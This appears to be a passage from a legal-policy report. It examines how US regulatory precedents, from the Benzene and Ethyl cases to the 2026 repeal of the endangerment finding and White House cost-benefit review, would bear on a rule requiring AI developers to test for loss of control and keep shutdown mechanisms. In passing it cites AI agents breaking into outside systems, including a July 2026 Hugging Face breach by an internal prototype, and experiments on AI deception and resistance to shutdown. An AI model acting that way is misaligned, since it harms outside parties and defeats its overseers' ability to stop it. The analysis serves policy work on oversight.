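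Stevens also suggested that OSHA use monitoring to correct its mistakes. If OSHA could justify a limit of 5 ppm but no lower, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less. The results would show whether the limit should be lower. An AI agency could copy this approach by placing its strictest duties on the models for which it has the best evidence and requiring developers of other models to monitor and report.

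These passages carry less authority than the requirement that OSHA find a significant risk. Four justices agreed on that requirement, but Justice Lewis Powell did not join the part of the opinion containing the "more likely than not" burden, the two numerical examples and the permission to use cautious assumptions, which left only Stevens, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart supporting it.

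### Powell, Rehnquist and the dissent

Powell thought OSHA had tried to make the necessary finding. It had concluded that the hazard was serious enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars, which he took to include a finding that the risk was significant. He also rejected the appeals court's view that OSHA must always put a number on the risk. If no known method could produce a reasonable estimate, the agency could rely on expert testimony and opinion. But it would need substantial evidence that estimation was impossible, as well as evidence that the risk was significant.

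Powell found the question close but agreed that OSHA had failed to prove its case. He added that the agency must also show that a standard's costs are reasonably related to its benefits. He reasoned that if OSHA made an industry spend money on one small risk, the industry might have less left to reduce larger ones.

Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided the statute's hardest question: whether to let some workers die because saving them would cost too much. The words "to the extent feasible" gave OSHA no guidance on how much safety to require, and he called them a "legislative mirage" that looked different to each member of Congress. He would have held that this part of section 6(b)(5) unconstitutionally gave lawmaking power to the Secretary of Labor wherever no safe level was known or achievable.

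Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined in dissent by Justices William Brennan, Byron White and Harry Blackmun, argued that Stevens had used a general definition to override a specific command. He said that Congress routinely put "reasonably necessary or appropriate" in regulatory statutes, and that the Court had never before read those words as a separate test that an agency must pass. He added that the debates about absolute safety concerned section 6(b)(5), which Congress had amended in response.

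Marshall also explained why better evidence might not arrive in time. Leukemia can appear from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and employers had not kept adequate records of benzene levels. Researchers therefore could not determine the effects of exposure at 1 to 10 ppm, and would not be able to for years. If OSHA had to produce a number anyway, he argued, it would either do nothing or mislead the public with an estimate built on arbitrary assumptions. The burden of that uncertainty would fall on workers, whom Congress had passed the Act to protect.

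Stevens answered that OSHA had refused to rely on an estimate of the risk, rather than tried and failed to make one. It refused partly because it believed the statute required absolute safety. This is a fair criticism of the agency's explanation, but it doesn't answer Marshall's objection that the threshold finding has little basis in the text. Marshall had the better argument about the wording of the Act, but Stevens was right to object to a policy that treated trivial and grave risks alike.

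Marshall's dissent also noted that a majority of the justices rejected the idea that OSHA must wait whenever it cannot quantify a risk. He counted Powell with the four dissenters, and he thought Stevens's opinion suggested the same view. This count is useful to an agency facing an unknown probability, but it is not a binding holding because no single opinion had five votes for that view.

### An early major questions case

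The opinion also rejected OSHA's reading because the Act contained no "clear mandate" for such "unprecedented power over American industry". Powell joined this part of the opinion, and Gorsuch treats the passage as a forerunner of the major questions doctrine.

Stevens worried about how many substances this power could reach. OSHA's research arm had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and the agency had tentatively decided that 269 of them were proven. Under OSHA's policy, evidence that a substance causes cancer at a high dose could justify the lowest feasible limit, even if every expert thought the remaining risk was trivial. Stevens added that such an open-ended power might be unconstitutional, so the Court should prefer a narrower reading. Powell gave no opinion on the constitutional point.

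An agency regulating AI would invite the same objection if it argued that any sufficiently capable model carries some risk of loss of control and that developers must therefore do everything feasible to prevent it. That argument would cover future models without evidence about them. The agency would be less open to the objection if it explained which capabilities and conditions make the risk significant, and exempted models that lack them.

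*Benzene* limited the agency less than the modern major questions doctrine often does. OSHA kept its authority over benzene and could reissue the same limit if it made the missing finding, whereas an agency that loses under the major questions doctrine cannot repair its rule with more evidence.

### Cotton dust and the second benzene rule

Stevens left open whether OSHA must weigh a standard's costs against its benefits once it has found a significant risk. The Court answered that question in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case. Textile companies had challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. They argued that OSHA had to show that the limit's benefits justified its costs.

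The Court ruled against them by five votes to three. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits in section 6(b)(5) when it placed workers' health above every consideration except feasibility. Stevens joined the four *Benzene* dissenters to form the majority. Powell, who had wanted OSHA to compare costs with benefits, took no part.

OSHA had little trouble showing a significant risk from cotton dust. The Senate committee that considered the 1970 Act had noted that byssinosis affected up to 30 percent of workers in some rooms of some cotton mills. Showing a significant risk was harder in *Benzene* because the disease was rare and researchers had linked it only to much higher exposures.

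Cost still limits what OSHA can require. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a standard can ruin some marginal firms but cannot threaten an industry's existence or cause massive dislocation. OSHA must also choose the least expensive measures that achieve the protection it wants. If an AI statute used the same wording, developers could not defeat a testing rule in court merely by showing that their costs from delays would exceed the rule's expected benefits. The White House could still object to the cost when it reviewed the rule.

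In 1987, OSHA reissued the 1 ppm benzene limit. This time it estimated that workers who breathed 10 ppm throughout a 45-year career would suffer about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000, compared with about 10 per 1,000 at 1 ppm. The estimates drew on further study of the Ohio workers, whose exposures OSHA had considered too uncertain to use in 1978.

The estimated risk at 10 ppm was 95 times Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example and nearly 200 times what the industry's witness had implied. OSHA was able to regulate a carcinogen under the *Benzene* plurality's test, as Stevens had promised. But workers spent nine more years under a limit that OSHA later estimated to be very dangerous, the kind of delay Marshall had feared.

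OSHA has since used a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a rough benchmark for significant risk, although Stevens offered it only as an illustration. Courts have applied the test to each hazard separately. In 1992, a federal appeals court threw out OSHA's limits for 428 air contaminants, partly because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance. An agency regulating AI should therefore not expect evidence of fraud or biased decisions by AI systems to prove a significant risk of loss of control.

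### Disasters at chemical plants

OSHA's 1992 standard on catastrophic chemical releases is a closer comparison for AI than the benzene rule, because it deals with sudden disasters. The agency began considering the problem after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. It proposed a rule in July 1990, after an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas killed 24 people.

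The standard requires companies to use documented management controls for the dangers of their own processes (OSHA, 2026), but it does not tell them how to build their plants. Companies must analyze what could go wrong, train workers, review safety before starting new equipment and investigate near misses. The imaginary AI rule would be similar, because developers would test for a failure most of them had never experienced.

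A plant might operate for decades without a disaster, so OSHA could not estimate the likelihood of one from that plant's record alone. Instead, it combined the records of many workplaces. It counted deaths and injuries in major accidents involving hazardous materials from 1983 to 1990, adjusted the figures using consultants' studies, and estimated an average of 330 deaths and about 1,900 injuries and illnesses a year. About 3 million workers at about 25,000 sites were at risk.

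These figures imply that about one worker in 9,000 died each year, or roughly five in 1,000 over a 45-year career, well above the one-in-a-thousand benchmark. There were about 2,640 deaths over the eight years, so most must have come from accidents much smaller than the Phillips 66 explosion. OSHA could call the risk of catastrophe significant because smaller accidents of the same general kind were frequent.

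OSHA had weaker evidence that the rule would work. It predicted that full compliance would reduce deaths and injuries by 80 percent after five years. The White House budget office called the rule's effectiveness uncertain and pointed to a power plant project where a safety program had reduced accidents by only 56 percent. OSHA answered that its own program was more comprehensive and would have the force of law. It also cited a company that had achieved a 97.5 percent reduction, and the opinions of companies and safety consultants.

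Congress made OSHA's task much easier. Four months after OSHA proposed the rule, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require OSHA to issue a chemical safety standard with 14 specified elements. OSHA could then say that Congress had "conclusively determined" that such a standard was necessary. The 1992 rule is therefore a good example of how an agency can calculate the risk of rare disasters, but it is weaker evidence that a court would accept the calculation without an order from Congress.

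### Which agencies must meet the test

*Benzene* interprets the Occupational Safety and Health Act, so it binds OSHA. Other agencies must follow their own statutes, some of which require less proof or put the burden on industry. Stevens pointed to the federal pesticide law, under which manufacturers must establish that their products remain safe. Congress could put the same burden on AI developers.

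The decision can still influence cases about other agencies. Marshall observed that many statutes contain the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and opponents of a rule can argue that it means the same thing in all of them. In a case about the invented 1975 statute on products that present an "unreasonable risk", developers would argue that a risk cannot be unreasonable unless it is at least significant. A judge might find that persuasive, although *Benzene* depended partly on other provisions of the 1970 Act and on the debates about it.

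OSHA cannot avoid the significant-risk test by declaring an emergency, because Stevens treated the "grave danger" needed for an emergency standard as harder to show than significant risk.

### How loss of control would fare

OSHA protects only employees. If Congress gave another agency the same statutory wording but told it to protect the public, that agency could issue the testing-and-shutdown rule only after finding that loss of control presents a significant risk and that the rule would reduce it.

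An agency would have the least trouble showing severity, because death is plainly a material harm and the worst form of loss of control could kill everyone. But both of Stevens's numerical examples concern one person's chance of dying, so they don't show how a court should treat a very small chance of very many deaths.

Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 340 million people in the United States. The expected loss would be 340 deaths a year, slightly more than the 330 in OSHA's 1992 rule. But each person's risk over 45 years would be about one in 22,000, far below the one-in-a-thousand benchmark. The agency would want to count expected deaths, and developers would want to use the individual risk. The Court in *Benzene* did not settle which measure is correct, though its examples favor the developers.

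The exposed population is also hard to define. OSHA could count the people who worked with benzene and measure the air they breathed. An AI model could harm people who had never used it, as when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If a model gained access to hospitals or power grids, the number of people at risk would depend on what it did there. The agency could reasonably say the whole public is exposed to the worst outcomes, but a court would still not know how large anyone's risk is.

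Probability is the hardest part to estimate. OSHA's 1987 estimate used deaths among workers with known jobs and roughly known exposures, and its 1992 estimate used eight years of accident reports. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control. Test results such as AISI's cannot replace those records because they measure misbehavior in one experiment, not deaths.

An agency might try to treat computing power or capability as a kind of dose and predict what more powerful models will do. But benzene researchers could extrapolate from leukemia deaths at high exposures, whereas AI researchers would have to extrapolate from contained incidents to a disaster that has never occurred. Even Marshall stressed that the uncertainty about benzene was over how large the benefit of regulation would be, not whether there would be one. Developers could argue that for rules meant to prevent loss of control,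 both the existence and the size of the benefit are uncertain.

The agency would do better to follow Powell's approach than to invent a number. It could commission several estimates, publish them with their assumptions, and explain why none is reliable enough to use. It could then rely on expert testimony, incident reports and experiments to argue that the risk is significant. If it declared the probability unknowable without first seeking estimates, it would repeat OSHA's 1978 mistake.

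The statute's wording would affect how much caution a court allowed. Stevens and Powell both relied on the phrase "best available evidence", which comes from the part of the Act about toxic materials and harmful physical agents, and a model that attacks computer networks is neither. Stevens left open whether related provisions on evidence apply to other safety standards. If Congress copied only the Act's general definition of a standard, the agency would have a weaker basis for asking judges to accept cautious assumptions.

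### What must be more likely than not

Under the plurality's burden of proof, an agency must show that it is more likely than not that a significant risk exists. The harm itself does not have to be more than 50 percent likely, since Stevens gave one-in-a-thousand odds as an example of a significant risk. An agency regulating AI would therefore have to convince a court that a significant risk probably exists, but that risk could be a small chance of disaster.

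This reading helps the agency, but it leaves a problem when experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Suppose the agency is weighing two theories of how advanced models behave. Under the first, which it gives a 30 percent chance of being right, each person has a one-in-100 chance of dying from loss of control. Under the second, which it gives a 70 percent chance, the risk is zero. Weighting each theory by its probability gives an average risk of three in 1,000, or three times the benchmark.

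Developers would say that the agency fails the test because there is a 70 percent chance that no risk exists. The agency would answer that a probability describes what people know, and that the risk is three in 1,000 given what they know now. Most people would say that a building with a 30 percent chance of containing a bomb is dangerous to enter before anyone has checked it, even though it probably contains no bomb. The agency's argument seems more sensible for making decisions, but the developers' argument fits the plurality's words at least as well.

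Stevens's opinion lets agencies use cautious assumptions, which might resolve the problem in the agency's favor. If reputable researchers support the first theory, the agency could base its regulation on it. Scientists disagreed similarly about whether benzene has a safe level. But only three justices joined that part of the opinion, and they were discussing carcinogens, for which scientists had long-established methods of estimating risk.

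The agency would also have to show that its rule would reduce the risk. The missed warning before the Hugging Face breach is some evidence that a monitoring duty would help. But the breach doesn't support a rule that requires testing only before public release, because an internal prototype carried it out.

An agency could learn from the 1992 chemical rule and begin with smaller harms. If AI agents often broke into outside systems or resisted being stopped, the agency could count those incidents, estimate the damage and find a significant risk without predicting a global catastrophe. Monitoring and shutdown requirements justified by the smaller incidents might also prevent a larger one. But a court would expect the rule to match the risk the agency had proved. Evidence of break-ins could support a requirement for better monitoring, but a ban on training the most powerful models would probably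 need evidence of a much greater danger.

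## Regulating on less proof: statutes that allow precaution

OSHA must find a significant risk because of the way the Supreme Court read OSHA's statute. Congress worded other safety statutes differently, and some of them let an agency act on much weaker evidence. The main phrases, in rough order from most to least demanding, are:

| Wording | Where it appears | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
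| "Has an adverse effect" | Clean Air Act of 1970, section 108 | Actual harm |
| "Imminent and substantial endangerment" | Emergency powers in several environmental laws | A serious danger that calls for prompt action |
| "Reasonably necessary or appropriate" | Occupational Safety and Health Act | A significant risk, as *Benzene* read the phrase |
| "Presents or will present an unreasonable risk" | Toxic Substances Control Act, section 6 | An unreasonable risk, before restricting a chemical |
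| "Will endanger" | Clean Air Act of 1970, section 211 | A significant risk of harm, even if harm is not probable |
| "May reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | Clean Air Act since 1977 | A reasoned prediction of danger |
| "May present an unreasonable risk" | Toxic Substances Control Act, section 4 | More than a theoretical basis for suspicion, before requiring tests |

The order is approximate because courts interpreted each phrase within its own statute. None of these laws covers AI models in general, but a court would probably look to them if Congress used similar words in an AI statute.

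### Lead in gasoline

The leading decision on precautionary wording is *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews most national environmental rules. The Clean Air Act let EPA control a gasoline additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The additive in dispute was lead, which refiners had used since 1923. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so researchers could not isolate the harm caused by lead from cars.

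EPA concluded that lead from cars presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. In 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce lead in gasoline in steps over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, and a panel of three judges set the rule aside. The full court then upheld it by five votes to four.

The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that something can endanger people without harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town but misses it. He also compared the wording with section 108, which then covered a pollutant only if it "has an adverse effect" on health. Listing a pollutant under section 108 started a program that every state had to carry out, and Wright thought it reasonable that Congress had required firmer proof before such a disruptive step.

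Ethyl, one of the companies, replied that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this too. In his view, danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public just as a greater risk of a lesser harm can.

The court also allowed EPA to rely on many studies that were each inconclusive but supported the same conclusion, without requiring a single decisive one. EPA could use policy judgment to decide how much risk was too much. The House had passed a bill requiring "specific findings" from scientific evidence, but Congress left that requirement out of the final law.

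*Ethyl* and *Benzene* both use the words "significant risk", but they require different proof. The *Benzene* plurality required OSHA to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. The *Ethyl* court let EPA reach its conclusion by weighing uncertain evidence, and checked only whether that conclusion had a rational basis.

*Ethyl* is also less vulnerable to the end of Chevron deference than many old rulings are. The judges said they owed EPA's interpretation great deference, but they also analyzed the text themselves and called EPA's reading "the correct one". In 1977 Congress changed the wording in several parts of the Clean Air Act to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". The Supreme Court later said Congress did this to approve *Ethyl*.

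### Probability times severity

Suppose one pollutant has a one-in-10 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected loss of 10 lives in each case. Under Wright's idea, an agency could reasonably treat the two dangers as equal, although the second disaster will almost certainly not happen. This approach helps an agency worried about loss of control, because it can count expected deaths across the whole population instead of only the risk to one person, the measure used in the *Benzene* examples.

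The method doesn't work if nobody knows the probability, because a wide range of possible probabilities gives an equally wide range of expected deaths. The agency could use the top of the range to justify a strict rule or the bottom to justify no rule.

If an agency only had to multiply probability by severity, it could regulate almost anything by describing a possible route to extinction. A one-in-34-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans also gives an expected loss of 10 lives, and no one can prove that so small a probability is really zero.

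Wright limited his principle in a footnote. He cited a 1975 case about the worst kind of nuclear reactor accident, which would have had horrible consequences. The court found the accident so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental study. Wright concluded that whether a slight risk of great harm counts as a danger depends on the facts of each case. An agency can therefore show a lower probability when the harm would be more severe, but the probability must still be more than negligible.

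### Asbestos in Lake Superior

A year before *Ethyl*, another court faced a danger that nobody could prove or rule out. The Reserve Mining Company dumped iron ore waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. Doctors knew that inhaling asbestos could cause cancer, but not whether swallowing it could. The trial court in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* called the scope of the hazard "impossible to accurately quantify", partly because related diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear.

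On appeal, the Eighth Circuit (1975) held that the discharges posed a "potential threat" to public health serious enough for a court to order the company to reduce it. The judges considered the probability of harm low because the theory about drinking water rested on higher rates of stomach and bowel cancer among asbestos workers, not on any known illness from the lake. They still found that the waste was "endangering" health under the water pollution law, because the theory was medically acceptable, though unproved, and the feared disease was cancer.

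Because the probability was unknown, the court considered whether the theory gave doctors a reasonable basis for concern. It also matched its order to the strength of the evidence. The company had to act promptly on the fibers it released into the air, where the link to cancer was stronger. It had a reasonable time to stop dumping into the water, and the court refused to close the plant at once.

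That approach suits AI loss of control better than multiplying probability by harm does. An agency could describe how it fears loss of control might happen, show that reputable researchers take the possibility seriously, and begin with measures such as monitoring. But the Eighth Circuit had evidence that similar fibers caused cancer when inhaled, and an agency regulating AI would have no comparable deaths to cite.

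Later evidence supported EPA's lead rule more strongly than the Lake Superior order. Blood lead levels fell as refiners removed lead from gasoline, and researchers found that lead harms children at doses doctors had once considered safe. In the Lake Superior case, later studies did not establish a serious threat from swallowing the fibers, according to Huch (2024). By then, the company had moved its waste disposal onto land. An agency that acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes impose costs that prove unnecessary, and Congress accepted some of those mistakes when it chose precautionary wording.

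### Testing a chemical and banning it

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets EPA require testing of a chemical on less proof than it needs to restrict one. EPA may restrict a chemical under section 6 only if the chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk". Section 4 lets EPA make companies test a chemical that "may present" such a risk, if existing data are insufficient and testing is necessary to fill the gap.

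The courts made restrictions very hard to justify. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which was already a proven cause of cancer. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban. At the time, the Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection, and the court found that EPA had not properly compared a ban with milder options. It also thought some of the bans cost far too much for each life they would save. The judges said unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not outweigh a large gap between measured costs and benefits. A rule to prevent AI loss of control would be hard to defend under that reasoning, because most of its benefit would be unquantified.

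Congress rewrote section 6 in 2016 and dropped the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though it still considers cost when it chooses among restrictions. Once EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate strictly enough that the chemical no longer presents that risk. The Second Circuit applied the new wording when it upheld a ban on selling methylene chloride, a paint remover, to consumers. The court found the ban a reasonable way to end the risk. In 2024 EPA issued a new ban on chrysotile asbestos, the only type that companies still imported.

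EPA has needed much less evidence to order tests. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), about the industrial chemical 2-ethylhexanoic acid. Animal studies suggested that it or similar chemicals might damage the liver, cause tumors and harm fetuses. About 400 workers handled it, but the manufacturers said gloves kept it off their skin. They also argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

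The court ruled that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that the chemical was toxic enough, and workers' exposure high enough, to create an unreasonable risk. EPA could infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical, without documenting a case of skin contact. Even a single exposure could be enough if it might be dangerous. In another case that year, an appeals court upheld a testing rule even though EPA had too little evidence of toxicity and exposure to justify regulation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988).

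If Congress applied the same two standards to AI models, the agency writing the imaginary AI rule could probably order developers to test for loss of control. It would have to show some basis for thinking that a model might evade control and might have enough access to do harm. The July 2026 incidents provide more than a theoretical basis for both. An order not to deploy a model that fails the tests would be a restriction, so the agency would have to meet the higher standard. The duty to keep a means of shutdown would probably also count as a restriction, since it changes how a developer operates without producing much information.

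A lack of data weakens the case for a restriction, but it is part of the legal case for requiring tests, and the results can then support a restriction. The 2016 law made this easier by letting EPA order testing without a full rulemaking and seek some information for a risk evaluation without first making the "may present" finding.

Testing first might not work as well for AI, for two reasons. First, testing can be slow. A federal committee recommended tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid in May 1984, and the last results arrived in June 1988. Developers would replace an AI model several times in four years. Second, the most realistic tests of an AI model, unlike tests of a chemical on rats, may be too dangerous to run, so testing may never produce the evidence a restriction needs.

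The 1988 decision would also help an agency less than it helped EPA, because the judges accepted EPA's reading under *Chevron*. A court interpreting "may present" in a new AI statute could not defer in that way. The contrast between "may present" and "presents or will present" would still give the agency a strong argument.

Hazardous-waste law covers waste that poses a "substantial present or potential hazard" when people handle it improperly, according to the statutory definition quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2000). EPA can therefore consider what the waste would do if safeguards failed. Similar wording for AI would let an agency select models by the damage they could cause outside human control, before estimating how likely they were to escape that control.

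### The rise and repeal of the endangerment finding

EPA's most ambitious use of precautionary wording concerned greenhouse gases. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act covers pollutants from new vehicles that cause or contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, EPA must find both that the air pollution may endanger people and that the emissions contribute to it. If it does, it has to regulate. Under the lead provision in *Ethyl*, by contrast, EPA could find a danger and still choose not to act.

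In 2003 EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it considered the science too uncertain. The Supreme Court rejected that refusal by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, and that EPA could not avoid a decision just by pointing to uncertainty. EPA would have to explain that the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment". Supporters of an AI rule could use the same argument against a reluctant agency, but only if Congress had given the agency a similar duty to decide.

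EPA made both findings in 2009. It concluded that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare through heat, extreme weather, rising seas and other effects. It also found that American vehicles contributed to the problem, although they produced only 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. EPA issued its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2010, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) recounts.

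The D.C. Circuit upheld the endangerment finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Industry groups had objected that EPA never specified how much warming, or how much risk, amounted to endangerment. Relying on *Ethyl*, the court held that EPA did not need a numerical threshold, because danger depends on both probability and severity. That holding is the most useful part of this history for an agency that cannot put a number on the risk of AI loss of control. However, EPA had far more evidence than such an agency would have, including measurements of warming already under way.

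The finding lasted until February 2026. In its EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency canceled it and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, effective April 20. EPA gave three main reasons:

- The best reading of section 202 covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not through global climate change.
- Under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have had to authorize such a large program clearly.
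- The standards are futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

EPA had also proposed to reject the science behind the 2009 finding but left that argument out of the final rule. The repeal therefore depends on EPA's argument that climate change is the wrong kind of danger for this statute, not on a claim that the danger is unproven. A later administration could make the same argument against an AI rule by deciding that "injury" in the rule's statute meant harm from physical products, and a low standard of proof would not protect the rule.

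Opponents say the Supreme Court already rejected much of EPA's case in 2007. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor and former Obama adviser, calls it a rehash of the arguments that lost then (quoted in Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). EPA's position depends partly on distinguishing "air pollutant", the term the Court interpreted in 2007, from "air pollution", the term EPA is interpreting now. The end of Chevron deference should not weaken the 2007 ruling, because the Court rejected EPA's reading rather than deferring to it. But all five justices in that majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain.

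The futility argument also faces two objections. First, when the Court considered in 2007 whether Massachusetts could sue, it rejected the idea that a small reduction in a global problem counts for nothing, since agencies usually deal with large problems in steps. Second, the challengers said in a July 2026 motion that EPA had based its final analysis on data and methods that the public did not see at the proposal stage. The motion is quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal.

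AI developers could similarly argue that a US rule would be futile if it left foreign developers free to build dangerous models, because it would barely reduce the global risk. The agency would have a better answer than EPA if American companies built most of the models capable of causing a catastrophe, because its rule would cover much more than 4.3 percent of the problem.

No court has yet decided whether the repeal is lawful. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in February, and a coalition that included 24 states followed in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that in April the D.C. Circuit postponed the main briefs until it had dealt with preliminary motions. The court still had not scheduled those briefs in mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment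 Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website skeptical of climate regulation. On October 5, a panel refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursues its challenge, according to Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026).

In September, EPA extended its argument to power plants, proposing to find that it has no authority over their greenhouse gases either (Doniger 2026, *Did the Sun Set Last Week on Suncor's Clean Air Act Preemption*). Doniger points out that this contradicts a brief in which the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that EPA did have that authority. A coalition of states and cities has challenged EPA's separate repeal of limits on power plant emissions (Setty 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

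### Catastrophes in environmental reviews

For decades one federal rule under the National Environmental Policy Act dealt expressly with unlikely catastrophes. The act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, including private projects they fund or license. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to describe the worst case when important information was missing. Critics complained that this encouraged speculation, and in 1986 the council replaced the instruction with a narrower one.

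Under the 1986 rule, an agency had to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low". Its analysis had to rest on credible scientific evidence, not pure conjecture. If the agency could not obtain missing information at a reasonable cost, it had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered and summarize the existing credible evidence. The agency therefore did not need to know a danger's probability before discussing it. Experiments on AI deception and shutdown, together with the July incidents, would probably have met the rule's evidence standard for at least some forms of loss of control.

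The rule no longer binds agencies. President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind the council's regulations in January 2025, and the council withdrew them all that year. The statute still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, but whether that includes a remote catastrophe depends on each agency's own procedures and on the courts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a review should cover, so it is now harder to challenge an agency for leaving out a remote disaster. Even the 1986 rule would have applied to AI only through a federal action with environmental effects, such as approving a data center on federal land. The agency would have had to study a possible catastrophe, but the rule would not have required anyone to prevent it.

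## Passing White House cost-benefit review

Even when a statute lets an agency act before anyone has proved harm, the agency must still compare the rule's costs with its benefits. Presidents have required such analyses for more than 40 years, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and the methods work best when an agency can estimate how likely a harm is. Nobody can do that with reasonable confidence for AI loss of control. In a 2022 Legal Planet blog post, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, law professor Daniel Farber writes that cost-benefit analysis has "a major blind spot" for harms whose probability is this uncertain.

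### What Executive Order 12866 requires

In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society would "outweigh" the costs. In 1993 President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 replaced that test with a softer one, which requires an agency to make "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The order counts benefits even when they are hard to quantify, so an agency may conclude that avoiding a catastrophe justifies a rule's cost even if it cannot put a dollar value on that benefit.

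The order makes a rule significant on any of four grounds:

- It would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment, or public health or safety.
- It would seriously conflict with another agency's actions.
- It would materially change the budgetary effects of grants, fees, loans or benefit programs.
- It raises novel legal or policy issues.

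Any significant rule needs an assessment of costs and benefits, but only rules in the first group need a full analysis that also compares the main alternatives. The imaginary testing-and-shutdown rule is significant because it is novel, but it might also need the full analysis. OIRA counts benefits as well as costs toward the $100 million, so the rule would fall in the first group if its agency claimed it would prevent very large losses.

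President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in April 2023 with Executive Order 14094. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, which restored the $100 million threshold.

If OIRA returns a draft rule, it must explain why in writing, and the agency generally cannot publish the rule until the review is finished. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the executive order that requires the review, but a court may examine the cost-benefit analysis if the agency relies on it to defend the rule.

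Under the order, agencies should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach". For example, under the *Cotton Dust* decision, OSHA cannot weaken a standard on toxic materials just because its costs exceed its benefits, but it still has to prepare the cost-benefit analysis. If Congress ordered an agency to require shutdown mechanisms for AI models by a certain date, OIRA could press for a cheaper version but could not lawfully cancel the requirement. If Congress said only that the agency "may" require them, the White House could stop the rule.

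### Two versions of Circular A-4

OIRA's staff check an agency's analysis against Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. In 2025 it went back to the 2003 version. The two texts differ on several points that affect rare catastrophes:

| Issue | 2003 version, now in force | 2023 version |
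|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3 percent and 7 percent, with an optional lower rate for effects on future generations | 2 percent, with lower rates for the distant future |
| Risk aversion | Agencies assume society is neutral toward risk, or explain why not | No general assumption of neutrality, and a method for adjusting values |
| Probability | Formal probability analysis for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more; scenarios where the science is too uncertain | More guidance on quantifying uncertainty, including the use of several models |
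| Irreversible effects | The value of waiting for information, weighed against harm from delay | Similar, with more attention to the cost of delay when harm cannot be undone |
| Effects outside the US | Reported separately | Part of the main analysis in some cases |
| Unquantified benefits | Professional judgment and break-even analysis | Also a summary table and a written description |

OMB (2023) explained its choices in a reply to 4,498 public comments and nine outside reviewers. Most of the objections it answered came from economists, business groups and state officials who thought the new text gave agencies too much freedom.

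#### Discounting the future

Agencies discount future benefits, counting a benefit as worth less the later it arrives. According to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research center at New York University's law school, the 2003 rate of 3 percent estimated how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and the 2003 rate of 7 percent estimated the return on private capital.

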